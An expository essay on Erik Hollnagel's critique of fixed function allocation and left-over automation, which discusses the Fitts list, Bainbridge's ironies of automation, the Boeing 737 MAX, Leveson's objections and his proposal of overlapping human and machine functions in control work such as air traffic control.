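# Erik Hollnagel on automation, function allocation and the human role

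## Dividing work between people and machines, and Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Erik Hollnagel is a Danish safety researcher who studies how people and machines share work in settings such as control rooms, cockpits and hospitals. He trained as a psychologist in Copenhagen and Aarhus, according to the PreAccident Investigation Podcast (2018), and later held chairs in computer science at Linköping, industrial safety at Mines ParisTech and patient safety at the University of Southern Denmark. He told PSNet that he has worked on safety problems since the late 1980s and came to health care when a Swedish university hospital wanted to upgrade its risk and safety training (*In Conversation With… Erik Hollnagel, PhD*, 2019). He has collaborated with David Woods since 1979 (Bade, 2008, *Cognitive systems*). In 1983 the two launched cognitive systems engineering, which studies people and their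 machines as a single working unit. Hollnagel also helped found resilience engineering, which examines how everyday work succeeds as closely as how it fails. Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues (2026), in *Resilience Engineering concepts, Safety-II language, FRAM practice, and co-creating communities*, credit him with giving patient safety an alternative to its older models of error and compliance.

Much of this work addresses the old design problem of deciding what people will do once a machine can do part of a job. Hollnagel objects both to automating whatever engineers can automate and to dividing work by a fixed list of human and machine strengths. He would deliberately make human and machine functions overlap. He draws on Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist whose 1983 paper explained how automation can make an operator's job harder.

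### Function allocation and the Fitts list

Function allocation means deciding which functions of a system people perform and which machines perform. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, count it among the most essential activities of human factors research, the study of how people work with equipment. In static allocation, designers fix the division at design time. The 2022 review *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* contrasts this with dynamic allocation, in which functions move between person and machine as the situation and the operator's mental load require.

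The American psychologist Paul Fitts gave the problem its classic form in 1951 in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a report he edited and wrote with nine others. They briefly analyzed the essential functions in air traffic control, then asked which should be done by human operators and which by machines. Their general answer was a list of eleven statements. They judged that people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large store of memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. They judged machines better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, computing, and doing many things at once.

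Engineers call this the Fitts list, or MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Read literally, it implies that each function should go to whichever of the two does it better, a rule Hollnagel calls the compensatory principle. But as de Winter and Dodou point out, Fitts and his colleagues warned in 1951 that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would later build, and they recognised that cost, training and the maintenance of skills might also matter to the decision.

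The list has nevertheless lasted, and it still has experimental support in some settings. *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025) describes a test of fixed divisions of labour between a person and a robot in a shared physical task. Participants preferred to control position and have the robot control force, which is consistent with the list, rather than the reverse. They also rated this division as more useful and satisfying than working unassisted. But they were physically engaged throughout the task, whereas Bainbridge's difficulties begin when the machine does the work and the person watches.

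### Control and the joint cognitive system

In this debate, control means the ability to keep a process on its intended course by noticing deviations, or better, anticipating them, and responding. A thermostat responds only after the temperature has drifted, whereas a person who sees snow coming can turn the heating up early. In *Human factors in control*, Hollnagel (2023) calls what the thermostat does compensatory control, and argues that machines are good at it and that people are good at anticipatory control.

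Hollnagel wants designers to judge people and machines together, as a joint cognitive system, by how well the whole system keeps control. An airliner's pilots and cockpit automation form one such system, and the test is whether the flight stays under control. High scores for the pilots and the automation separately would not show that they can do this together.

Cognitive systems engineering began with a fairly demanding definition of "cognitive". In *Cognitive systems engineering* (1983, reprinted 1999), Hollnagel and Woods defined a cognitive system as one that produces intelligent action. Such a system pursues goals by manipulating symbols and using knowledge of the world. It is adaptive, can view a problem in more than one way, and uses knowledge of itself and its environment to plan and modify what it does. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) still quotes this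 definition.

Hollnagel and Woods loosened the definition of a cognitive system in their 2005 book, which Bade reviewed. They count any system as cognitive if it can use experience to change how it behaves in pursuit of "anti-entropic ends", which roughly means that it maintains order against disturbance. *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, from the University of St Andrews, describes such a system more simply as one that can control what it does. The later definition leaves out symbol manipulation and covers organisations and combinations of machines as well as a person with a computer.

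### What the designer leaves to the operator

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) draws mainly on the process industries, where operators supervise a plant from a control room, and takes some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean circumstances that produce the direct opposite of what one would expect. The classic aim of automation was to replace human control, planning and problem solving. Yet even a highly automated electric power network needs people to supervise, adjust, maintain and improve it. Bainbridge argued that the operator's contribution may become more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced.

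Bainbridge's argument starts with a designer who regards operators as unreliable and inefficient and therefore wants them out of the system. She pointed out that designers make errors too, and that these can be a major source of operating trouble. She admitted that figures on this were hard to get, because people who had collected them were reluctant to publish data so difficult to interpret. She also pointed out that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator every task the designer could not work out how to automate. The result can be an arbitrary collection of duties, with little thought given to supporting the person who must carry them out. Hollnagel later called this way of dividing work the left-over principle.

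People are left with two kinds of task, monitoring the automatic system and taking over (or calling someone more experienced) when it goes wrong. Taking over requires manual skill to stabilise the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault.

Manual skill decays without use. Bainbridge cited studies of operators who had to move a process from one level to another. Experienced operators used the fewest possible actions and the output moved smoothly to its new value, whereas with inexperienced operators it swung back and forth around the target. The finer parts of the skill, such as the size and timing of each correction, deteriorate most, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a novice again. Such an operator can no longer act confidently on a prediction and has to wait for feedback. If the feedback looks wrong, it is hard to know whether the plant has a fault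 or the last correction was poor. Repairing poor corrections adds to the workload. When the operator has to take over, something is probably already wrong with the process and unusual actions are necessary, so the operator ought to be more skilled and less heavily loaded than average.

Diagnosis suffers for related reasons. People retrieve knowledge efficiently from long-term memory when they use it often, and Bainbridge held that operators develop working knowledge of a plant only by using that knowledge and getting feedback on whether it was effective. Operators can understand and recall little of the theory they learn in a classroom without practical exercises. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. She offered no measurements to support this prediction.

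An operator also needs a picture of what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge described this picture as richer than a set of readings because it consists of predictions and decisions about the process that will be useful later, including the operator's own planned actions. It takes time to build, so manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who must suddenly take over from an automatic controller doesn't have that time, and can act quickly only on minimal information.

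People also fail at monitoring. Citing the vigilance studies of the psychologist N. H. Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm must therefore detect rare abnormalities, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Plants traditionally tried to make operators pay attention by having them keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

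The more serious difficulty is that the operator must make sure the automatic control system is working, even though it was installed because it did the job better than the operator. Where engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, using more dimensions and more exact criteria, so no human can check in real time that the computer is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the computer is used because human judgment is inadequate for these decisions, the operator has no sound basis for overruling it. Bainbridge called this monitoring an impossible task. Her argument applies to checking while the process runs and does not rule out a slower review afterwards.

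Automation also made the work worse for operators. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where night-shift operators went back to manual control unless managers were there to stop them. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people. Without it, the operator's job is boring but carries great responsibility, and it gives operators no chance to acquire or maintain the abilities that responsibility requires.

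Bainbridge summed up the problem in the paradox that automation gives the operator a task possible only for someone already in on-line control, that is, directly engaged in running the process.

### Bainbridge's remedies and their limits

Most of the remedies try to restore some of that engagement. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period each shift. If that suggestion is "laughable", they need simulator practice. A primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a high-fidelity one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody knows about, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. The most successful automated systems, in which operators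 rarely intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

For monitoring, Bainbridge recommended artificial help, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", but warned that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse people. Displays of target values are of limited help, because an operator will not watch a screen for a failure that almost never happens. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for its effects until the trend is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor unusual movements in the variables and to fail obviously. She rejected graceful degradation, a gradual loss of performance, as a goal for computers. She described it as an advantage that the Fitts list gives to people, although it is not among the eleven entries in the 1951 list.

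If a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should use methods and criteria the person can follow, and decide at a rate the person can keep up with. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace its reasoning to find where the disagreement starts. Bainbridge accepted that such a computer might be technically less efficient.

Bainbridge divided responses to failure between operators and automatic systems mainly according to the time available. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. An aircraft in flight has to be stabilised instead. Manual shutdown is workable when the process can run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For somewhat faster failures, heavily practised responses can give the operator more time. When a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning,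 as can happen in a pressurised water reactor, even an operator with a current picture of the plant cannot help. Bainbridge held that a reliable automatic response is then necessary, whatever it costs, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

In 1983 Bainbridge cited Wiener and Curry (1980) and Rouse (1981), who had written that the Fitts list approach of assigning people and machines the tasks each does best was no longer sufficient. The approach neglects how the two work together, and how to keep the operator effective by supporting skill and motivation. De Winter and Dodou reply that Fitts and his co-authors had already identified problems that later became known as ironies of automation. For instance, they urged great caution about assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over after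 a breakdown. But a designer who uses the list alone does not get these warnings.

Bainbridge looked instead to collaboration, in which a computer supports a person who stays involved in decisions. The computer might give advice, catch errors, improve displays or take over some of the work when the load is high. Early studies gave mixed results. In one, computer aid made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. In another, people did better with manual control when managing a single control loop, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Operators also had to know which tasks the computer was handling and how. Otherwise there was confusion, much as in a human team whose responsibilities are not clearly allocated. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when not under time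 pressure, and that resolving the difficulties she described would take even more technological ingenuity than classic automation.

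## Hollnagel's case against left-over automation and fixed function allocation

### Three philosophies of automation

Hollnagel distinguishes three "philosophies" of automation. Two are the left-over principle, which Bainbridge criticised before it had that name, and the compensatory principle behind the Fitts list. The third is the complementarity principle, under which designers look for the division of work that preserves people's skills and their control of the process. Hirose (2020), in *Envisioning Emergent Behaviors of Socio-Technical Systems Based on Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, cites a paper that Hollnagel wrote with Andreas Bye in 2000 for all three. Hollnagel gives each philosophy a main concern and a model of the operator in his 2023 slides:

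| Principle | Main concern | Picture of the operator | View of "human error" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-over | Efficiency | None | One wholesale category |
| Compensatory | Usability of the interface | An information processor with limited capacity and stable abilities | The product of an "error mechanism" |
| Complementarity | Staying in control of the situation | A cognitive system that acts and adjusts in a continuing cycle | Loss of control, seen in its working context |

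A designer who follows the left-over principle needs no model of the operator, because people get whatever tasks are not automated. The compensatory principle requires a model, but it treats human abilities as fixed quantities that a designer can look up. Complementarity starts from what the operator needs to understand. In *Human-machine function allocation* (1999), Bye, Hollnagel and Brendeford argued that designers should allocate functions to maximise the operator's understanding of the situation and ability to handle unexpected events.

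Hirose gives steelmaking as an example of left-over work. An engineer at a steel company reported that material flows better when staff adjust what share goes straight to the next process instead of into storage. Nobody at the plant could explain systematically why this works. Experienced workers who are now retiring hold much of this kind of knowledge, and a designer who never modelled the operator has no record of it.

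### Capabilities, failures and handovers

The compensatory principle requires a stable description of what people and machines can do, but Hollnagel objects that nobody can describe these capabilities apart from the context of their use. An air traffic control example in his slides illustrates this, although he uses it mainly to contrast prescribed work with actual work. A German controller clearing an arriving flight in standard phraseology needs 4.7 seconds, while one who opens with the local greeting "Gude" and drops some of the prescribed words needs 3.0. With 50 arrivals an hour and about 14 transmissions for each, saving even one second per transmission frees more than 11 minutes of radio time an hour. A list of human weaknesses would count departing from the standard wording as unreliability, but at a busy airport it helps the controller keep up with the traffic. It could also cause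 a misunderstanding, and the slides quote an official expectation that clear, unambiguous phraseology will reduce runway incursions. The habit can therefore be a strength or a weakness, depending on the traffic and on who is listening.

Hollnagel also denies that automation makes a system more reliable by removing human error. In his words, it "does not reduce the number of failures but changes the failure modes". The claim that failure modes change is much easier to support than the claim that failures don't become fewer. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and one of Hollnagel's harshest critics, describes a changed failure mode in *Safety III* (2020). In some incidents an autopilot compensated for a failing engine, and the pilots learned of the problem only when the autopilot could no longer do so, which left them too little time to diagnose it. But Hollnagel's slides contain no count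 of failures before and after automation, and it is hard to see why the total should never fall. Even Hirose, who is sympathetic to Hollnagel, writes that automation contributes to safe and efficient operation in transport, nuclear power and manufacturing.

The gains may be smaller than designers expect, partly because organisations use them to increase output. Hollnagel cites the "law of stretched systems", which he credits to Lawrence Hirschhorn. It holds that people use every improvement to run a system harder and faster, up to its full capacity. For example, an airport that uses a better landing aid to fit in more landings may end up with no more margin for error than before.

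Hollnagel objects to handovers because the boundary between human and machine control is blurred in practice, although designers generally assume it is crisp. He attributes this to designers specifying the conditions for a handover imprecisely and to people acting in anticipation of events. A driver who sees a lorry begin to drift may brake before the car's automation has detected anything that would trigger a handover. The driver may be right to brake, or may interfere with a manoeuvre the car was already handling. A rule that assigns control according to the condition does not settle such cases, because the driver's assessment of the condition differs from what the car has detected.

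### Substitution and the systems of the 1950s

All of this rests on what Hollnagel calls the substitution principle, the assumption that a machine can take over a person's task without changing the rest of the system. Hollnagel and Dekker describe it as the belief that artefacts are neutral, so that introducing one has only the intended effects. The principle depends on parts being interchangeable, as when a mechanic replaces a worn bolt with an identical one whose only function is to hold other parts together. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that substitution generally works only when parts do not interact and there is no appreciable wear. When parts interact, replacing one changes the demands on the others.

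A person who gives up a task also gives up the information and practice that came with it, so automating one function can worsen an operator's performance of another that the designer did not change. Hollnagel published his account of the principle in 1999, but others made the criticism too. According to de Winter and Dodou, Sarter and colleagues had coined the phrase "substitution myth" in 1997. Hollnagel has kept returning to the theme, complaining in *The Many Meanings of AI* that people often use technology to replace human functions rather than to support them.

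In his slides, Hollnagel concedes that function allocation was a meaningful problem for the "tractable" systems that existed when Fitts's group formulated it. He says the method works only if human and machine capabilities can be used as building blocks, the system has a clear and stable boundary, and designers can fully specify the functions the system needs. Full specification in turn requires a linear system in a stable or controlled context. He thinks technological and social change has since produced systems that nobody can specify so completely.

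The concession narrows his claim. If fixed allocation fails because these conditions no longer hold, it should still be acceptable where they do, for instance in a self-contained machine doing a repetitive job. The history complicates the concession slightly, because Fitts and his colleagues were writing about air traffic control, which is also Hollnagel's main example of work that no longer fits the method. They already doubted that people could take over from complex machines at short notice.

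### The automaton argument

In their 2024 paper, Hollnagel and Dekker try to show formally how designers come to treat people as machines. They begin with the standard definition of a finite automaton, a device that is always in one of a limited number of states. It consists of five things:

A = (We, O, S, λ, δ)

- We contains every input the machine can recognise.
- O contains every output it can produce.
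- S contains the internal states it can be in.
- λ: S × We → S gives the next state for each combination of current state and input.
- δ: S × We → O gives the output for each combination of current state and input.

When a person operates such a machine, their actions are its inputs. The machine works as intended only if each action belongs to We and has the meaning the designer gave it. Hollnagel and Dekker identify two ways this can fail. The machine may not recognise the input, because λ and δ are undefined for it, and then it does nothing or moves to a default state. Or it may misread the input and enter a state nobody anticipated. They think misreading happens easily with physical actions such as throwing a switch or opening a valve.

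An invented autopilot illustrates both failures. It has one dial, numbered from 0 to 60, and a button that switches between two modes. In angle mode, "33" tells the aircraft to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. In rate mode, "33" tells it to descend at 3,300 feet per minute. In the notation above:

δ(angle, 33) = descend at 3.3 degrees

δ(rate, 33) = descend at 3,300 feet per minute

If the pilot tries to enter 75, the autopilot has no rule for it and ignores it. If the pilot enters 33 believing the autopilot is in angle mode when it is in rate mode, the aircraft descends roughly four times as fast as intended, because a 3.3-degree descent at 140 knots loses only about 800 feet a minute. The autopilot has followed δ exactly, so the mistake is visible only in a description that includes both the pilot's belief and the machine's state.

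Something similar happened on American Airlines flight 965, which crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. Hirose recounts that a late runway change left the pilots very short of time. One of them entered "R" into the flight computer to select a navigation beacon called Rozo. The computer selected Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, because it listed frequently used waypoints ahead of nearer ones. The pilot accepted the entry without cross-checking it, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains.

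The machine's output is the user's input, and the user must interpret it correctly and choose one of the responses that the machine accepts. Hollnagel and Dekker conclude that the designer has to consider the user as a finite automaton too, and that the design forces the user to function as one. Their example is a menu, which limits the user to a short list of options. But people interpret information in indefinitely many ways depending on context, so no designer can list every interpretation in advance.

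Part of this conclusion is stronger than the formalism supports. The definition requires a person's response to fall within a set of recognised inputs, but it doesn't limit how the person arrives at that response. A doctor may reason for an hour before choosing one of three options on a screen. The argument does succeed against a designer who assumes that everyone will respond to a given display in the same way, since that amounts to giving the user a fixed δ.

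Hollnagel and Dekker add that the automaton is also a poor description of the machine when the machine works with a person. A complete table of the invented dial's states and outputs, for example, would reveal no fault. The formalism may still be compatible with Hollnagel's own approach. Slater (2025), in *The FRAM Function as a Turing Machine*, finds close parallels between an automaton and a function in the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), Hollnagel's technique for modelling how activities in a workplace affect one another.

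### From the ironies of automation to the ironies of human factors

Hollnagel and Dekker adopt Bainbridge's argument that designers leave operators the tasks they cannot automate, then ask the operators to supervise a machine installed to outperform them. They add the substitution principle, which they say she did not address explicitly. That is fair, although she came close when she observed that automation can make the difficult parts of an operator's task harder by taking away the easy parts. This is an example of interacting parts.

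Their larger addition is to extend "irony" from automation to training, procedures and design, the other standard remedies of human factors engineering. They argue that engineers use all of these to suppress variation in human performance, even though the resulting systems depend on that variation to work.

Hollnagel's slides repeat Taylor and Garvey's 1959 comparison of training to Procrustes, the robber of Greek legend who stretched his guests or cut off their legs to fit his bed. Training can "shorten" people by confining them to the prescribed task, or "lengthen" them by adding skills that a difficult machine demands. Hollnagel predicts that both kinds of training fail under pressure, because people revert to their normal behaviour. People whose training confined them would intervene too much and too early, while those whose training stretched them would do too little, too late. The slides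 also quote Taylor and Garvey's warning that training can hide a bad design. Well-trained operators may perform equally well on a good system and a poor one until they come under stress.

The irony of procedures comes from the difference between what designers and managers suppose happens (work-as-imagined) and what actually happens (work-as-done). Procedures describe work-as-imagined, so in an unforeseen situation breaking them can be safer than following them. Bainbridge had largely made this point in 1983, when she wrote that procedures cannot cover every possibility and that designers therefore expect the operator to fill in the gaps.

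Hollnagel and Dekker's design example is a study by Cook and Woods (1996) of new equipment for monitoring heart surgery patients. Before each procedure, technicians had to plug in the cables, label each channel, zero the sensors and assign the right channels to a particular window to get a usable display. They came to call the result the "normal" screen. The equipment worked as well as it did partly because staff did tasks that its designers had not planned for.

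The paper's most serious example is the Boeing 737 MAX, where an attempt to make new pilot training unnecessary created a need for it. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing everyone on board. Boeing had added software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down. Hollnagel and Dekker write that its purpose was to smooth out differences between the MAX and earlier 737s for certification, and that Boeing insisted pilots moving from the older models needed no additional training. Boeing introduced the aircraft without telling pilots or airlines about the software. When MCAS activated wrongly, the crews faced a failure that neither their training nor their procedures had prepared them for.

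The official investigation supports much of this reading. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examined how Boeing had assessed the hazard. According to *Flying* magazine, Boeing omitted specific MCAS training because it assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction as runaway trim, a fault they already knew. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said neither crew had responded as Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expected. The pilots were dealing with several alarms at once.

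In their 2024 paper, Hollnagel and Dekker say that they adopt Bainbridge's definition of irony, but they change it. Bainbridge defined irony as a result opposite to the expected one, whereas they say she defined it as a solution that expands a problem instead of solving it. Their wording resembles her abstract, which says that automation may "expand rather than eliminate" problems with the human operator, but that is her thesis about automation, not her definition of irony.

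The change in definition makes the later claims harder to prove. Bainbridge thought it ironic that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, which could be true even if automation made the plant safer overall. Under the 2024 definition, a remedy is ironic only if it makes the problem larger. Hollnagel and Dekker claim that constraining people through training or design increases the variability of their performance. They give cases in which people had to improvise around a design, but no measurements of variability before and after. Most of their examples fit Bainbridge's definition better than the one they attribute to her.

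### De Winter and Dodou's defence of the Fitts list

De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory that explains which functions designers have already automated, not as a guide to engineering decisions. They judge it on six criteria from cognitive science: plausibility, explanatory adequacy, interpretability, simplicity, descriptive adequacy and generalisability. In their view, the list captures the most important regularity of automation, that designers automate a function when a machine does it better. They also consider it easy to understand and consistent with practice in aviation, robotics and driving. As evidence, they quote Hollnagel himself, who wrote with Cacciabue in 1999 that machines usually handle data acquisition and automatic control while operators keep diagnosis, planning and decision making.

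Generalisability is the weakest of the six. De Winter and Dodou argued in 2011 that people in highly automated systems still did the pattern recognition, inductive reasoning and improvisation that the list assigns to them. They acknowledged that computers had begun to overtake people at some of these tasks, and AI has since gone much further.

Hollnagel's best reply is that describing accurately what designers do does not justify it. If designers regularly automate whatever machines do better, the list will predict their decisions, but operators will still lose the skills they need when the machine fails. De Winter and Dodou also deny that the list treats people as replaceable, pointing out that distinctively human abilities are central to it. But the substitution principle concerns what happens to the rest of the work after a machine takes over one function. A designer can value human judgment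 and still fail to notice that automating routine tasks has deprived operators of information they need to exercise it.

They are more convincing about the 1951 report as a whole. Fitts's group warned that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot might lose skill in manual control. The group also wrote that a controller could not decide intelligently in an emergency without understanding the traffic at that moment and for a short time before it. They wanted human roles to be active, and they distinguished four degrees of automation, from fully automatic control to human control with machine assistance. The report's foreword includes a warning against relying exclusively on a "machine" model of human behaviour. Hollnagel and Dekker quote Fitts on the "relative fallibility" of people and present him as a source of the view that humans are at best fallible machines. This is unfair to the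 report, but it doesn't weaken the case against using the list by itself. Fitts came to share some of that dissatisfaction and wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into "the trap of trying to make a list".

De Winter and Dodou's most damaging objection is that complementarity is hard to test and does not tell an engineer whether to automate a particular function. If the design goal is to preserve control, almost any accident can be explained afterwards as a loss of control. More exact methods have had trouble too, which weakens the case for them but does not make Hollnagel's principle easier to test. Jamieson and Skraaning describe a "frustrating discrepancy" between what models of automation predict and what happens in practice. They also cite a 1985 review by Price, which found allocation methods generally hard to apply nearly 35 years after Fitts's report.

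### Leveson's charge of misdescription

Leveson argues that Hollnagel attacks a kind of safety engineering that hardly anyone practises. She criticises his 2014 and 2018 books on "Safety-I", his name for trying to stop things going wrong, and "Safety-II", his proposal to study how things go right. The 2014 book contains an earlier version of the automaton argument. Leveson objects that finite automata describe computers and finite-state machines but not all machines, and that nothing in the definition makes designers think of people as automata. She asks for citations or examples of engineers who do.

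Her own account of the human role is nearly the reverse. Engineers automate the functions that need repeatability, she writes, and keep people in systems because people can vary what they do and deal with the unexpected. If engineers could write procedures for operators to follow strictly, they would automate the job. She also rejects the idea that people stay because they are cheap, noting that airline executives would love to replace their expensive pilots.

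The 737 MAX is the kind of example Leveson asks for. Boeing's hazard assessment depended on pilots responding to a particular malfunction in a particular way, which is how one specifies a component. The NTSB also faulted the FAA's guidance on assumed pilot responses, so the problem went beyond one manufacturer. But the case does not show that engineers generally think this way, and the NTSB treated the assumptions as inadequate. Leveson is right that Hollnagel's broad statements about what engineers believe need more evidence than he gives.

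Leveson's description of good practice also somewhat resembles the left-over principle. If engineers automate whatever they can specify and keep people for the remainder, operators receive the tasks that nobody could work out in advance. Leveson answers that engineers must then design the system so that people can do those tasks. Operators need to learn of a hazard in time, have accurate information about the state of the system, and have some effective action available. At Fukushima, she writes, the operators might have coped, but the electrical supply they needed was in a basement that the tsunami flooded. This requirement goes well beyond leaving people the remainder, and it meets Bainbridge's complaint that designers give operators too little support, but it does not by itself ensure that operators get enough regular practice to use that support.

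Leveson also accuses Hollnagel of concentrating on operators and neglecting the design of the systems they work in. She says she relied only on his two Safety-II books, and the criticism does not fit his work on function allocation well, because that work is about designing the whole system. Her warning about variability is more convincing, because some variation is dangerous and engineers rightly block it with measures such as locked cockpit doors and software that flags a lethal prescription. Hollnagel and Dekker accept that variability must stay "within acceptable limits", but they do not explain how a designer should determine those limits before an accident reveals them.

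## Hollnagel's alternative of joint systems with overlapping functions

Hollnagel's alternative to fixed allocation is function congruence, in which designers deliberately give people and machines overlapping functions so that work can move between them as conditions change. He set out the idea in a 1999 book chapter, where he objected that every function allocation method begins by breaking the work into separate pieces. People do not usually share work that way. For example, two cooks in a small kitchen can both plate a dish, and whoever is free does it.

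In his 2023 slides, Hollnagel pairs congruence with the complementarity principle. The aim of complementarity is to preserve skill and control, and overlap is a means of doing so. One part of this idea, treating people and technology as a functional unity, is not new, as Norros and Salo (2009) point out in *Design of joint systems*.

### From goals to overlapping functions

Together, the slides and the 1999 chapter imply a design method that starts with the purpose of the joint system, although the slides don't set it out in numbered steps. In *A function-centred approach to joint driver-vehicle system design* (2006), Hollnagel rejected both human-centred and machine-centred design because each sets one part of the system against the other. He started from the purpose of driving, which is to get through traffic safely. In air traffic control, a designer would write down a function such as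 "keep aircraft apart" before deciding whether anybody should watch a radar screen, because a task like "watch the screen" already assumes how functions are allocated between people and machines.

Hollnagel then has the designer draw the system's boundary by asking whether each object or function matters to the system's ability to keep control, and whether the system can control it effectively.

| | Matters for keeping control | Irrelevant to keeping control |
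|---|---|---|
| **System can control it** | Must include it | May include it |
| **System cannot control it** | Control it indirectly, if feasible | Exclude it |

A controller's radio and conflict-detection software clearly belong inside the joint system. A thunderstorm also matters. Nobody can control it, but controllers can limit its effects by routing aircraft around it.

The answers depend on whose control the designer has in mind. Pilots and cockpit automation form one joint system, and adding air traffic management makes a larger one. Harris explains that Hollnagel compared these layers to the skins of an onion, and that the unit of analysis determines where the boundary falls. Hollnagel applied the idea in *Flight decks and free flight* (2007) to proposals that would let pilots choose their own routes and take more responsibility for avoiding other aircraft. He expected them to change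 work substantially in the air and on the ground, whereas others saw them as an addition to the pilots' duties. The boundary test can help a designer notice who else a change will affect, but it cannot settle a disagreement between designers who have chosen different units of analysis.

Next, the designer ensures that more than one part of the system can perform each important function. If a controller and a computer can each detect conflicts, choose solutions and send instructions, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible arrangements, whereas static allocation permits only one. Some of these will be unusable at any moment, so in his chapter, Hollnagel calls for rules to guide redistribution that account for limited resources and dependencies between functions. For example, a computer cannot send the controller's solution before receiving it, and a controller already talking to 15 aircraft has little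 attention to spare for a task the computer hands back.

A designer can choose among arrangements using Bye, Hollnagel and Brendeford's criterion, which is how well the operator understands the plant and is prepared for the unexpected. Their 1999 paper came out of work on nuclear control rooms at the Halden Reactor Project, a research programme in Norway. They modelled the functions of both the plant and the operator to work out how much information the operator needs, and this was meant to guide the allocation of functions. A designer who allocates functions first and designs the displays afterwards may discover too late that the operator's remaining tasks don't provide enough information to understand the plant.

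### Who monitors and who controls

Hollnagel's slides divide the work into monitoring, which includes detecting a problem, and control, which includes mitigating it. A person or a machine can do either, which gives four combinations:

| Monitoring | Control | Role of automation | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | None (conventional manual control) | Operators stay in the loop | Operators may become overloaded and delay the system |
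| Human | Machine | Amplifies performance | Better compensatory control | Dependence on automation, loss of comprehension |
| Machine | Human | Amplifies attention and recognition | Less monotony | Dependence on automation, degraded attention |
| Machine | Machine | Takes over | Effective in the conditions it was designed for | Loss of understanding and skills |

Suppose two aircraft are flying at 35,000 feet on routes that cross. Each travels at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute, and each is 80 miles from the crossing point. They will meet in 10 minutes unless somebody intervenes.

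Under manual control, the controller notices the conflict on the display and tells one pilot to climb 1,000 feet. This doesn't rely on conflict software that could fail, but a controller busy with other aircraft may see the problem late or have to delay traffic to keep up.

If the controller monitors and the software controls, the controller spots a conflict between two aircraft and hands it to the software, which works out a climb, sends the instruction and corrects any deviation. If the software fails halfway through the climb, the controller knows that the two aircraft were in conflict but may not know what the software had planned to do next.

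With the roles reversed, software raises an alert and the controller chooses the solution. Controllers already have tools like this. The *Review of Automation Policies* (2024), from the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), mentions short-term conflict alerts and medium-term conflict detection. The controller keeps practising solutions, but cannot tell from the lack of an alert whether there is no conflict or the software has failed silently. A controller who has learned to wait for alerts may not be scanning for conflicts.

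When the machine does both jobs, it normally solves the conflict before the controller has any reason to look. If it fails without raising an alert and the controller finds out with three minutes left, the aircraft are 24 miles from the crossing point. The controller must recognise the failure, work out where the aircraft are, find this conflict among any others and solve it, using skills they rarely practise.

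Hollnagel gives no measurements for these gains and losses. Good design can reduce some of the losses, for instance by having the software signal its own failure. Function congruence also lets a team move between the four combinations, which could be useful as traffic changes. According to IFATCA's guidance, *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024), having AI complete simple tasks would help a controller in heavy traffic but harm one in light traffic, who would have too little to do to stay engaged. Software might therefore resolve routine conflicts during the morning rush and return them to the controller at midday, while still checking for any that the controller misses.

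Hirose explored this kind of collaboration by simulating a car that drives itself within set conditions but relies on the driver to take over in an emergency. The model had nine functions, including the driver's attention to traffic and the car's alerts, with 19 possible links between them. Hirose concluded that drivers must stay involved even when the automation does most of the driving. The study illustrates Hollnagel's reasoning but is weak evidence for it, because the simulation had no real drivers and deliberately left out physical distances and the exact time needed for a handover. Hirose acknowledged that, in another simulation in the same thesis, analysts had to weight the working conditions by judgment and the results were qualitative.

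### Why Hollnagel thinks control needs people

Hollnagel draws on the law of requisite variety, which the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. In *Staying in nested loops*, Hollnagel (2024) restates the law: a regulator loses control when something happens that it cannot recognise or cannot respond to. A regulator here is whatever keeps a process on course, whether a mechanical device, a pilot or a government agency.

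Suppose 12 different disturbances can affect a process, the regulator has four responses, and any one response gives a different result for each disturbance. The regulator must use at least one response for three or more disturbances, so there will be at least three different results. To get the same result every time, it needs 12 responses.

James Watt's centrifugal governor of 1788 needed little variety, because the steam engine it regulated was strictly deterministic. Air traffic is far less predictable. Designers can prepare only for events they have experienced or can imagine, and Hollnagel argues that these are few compared with the combinations that may occur during a system's lifetime, so operators have to handle the rest.

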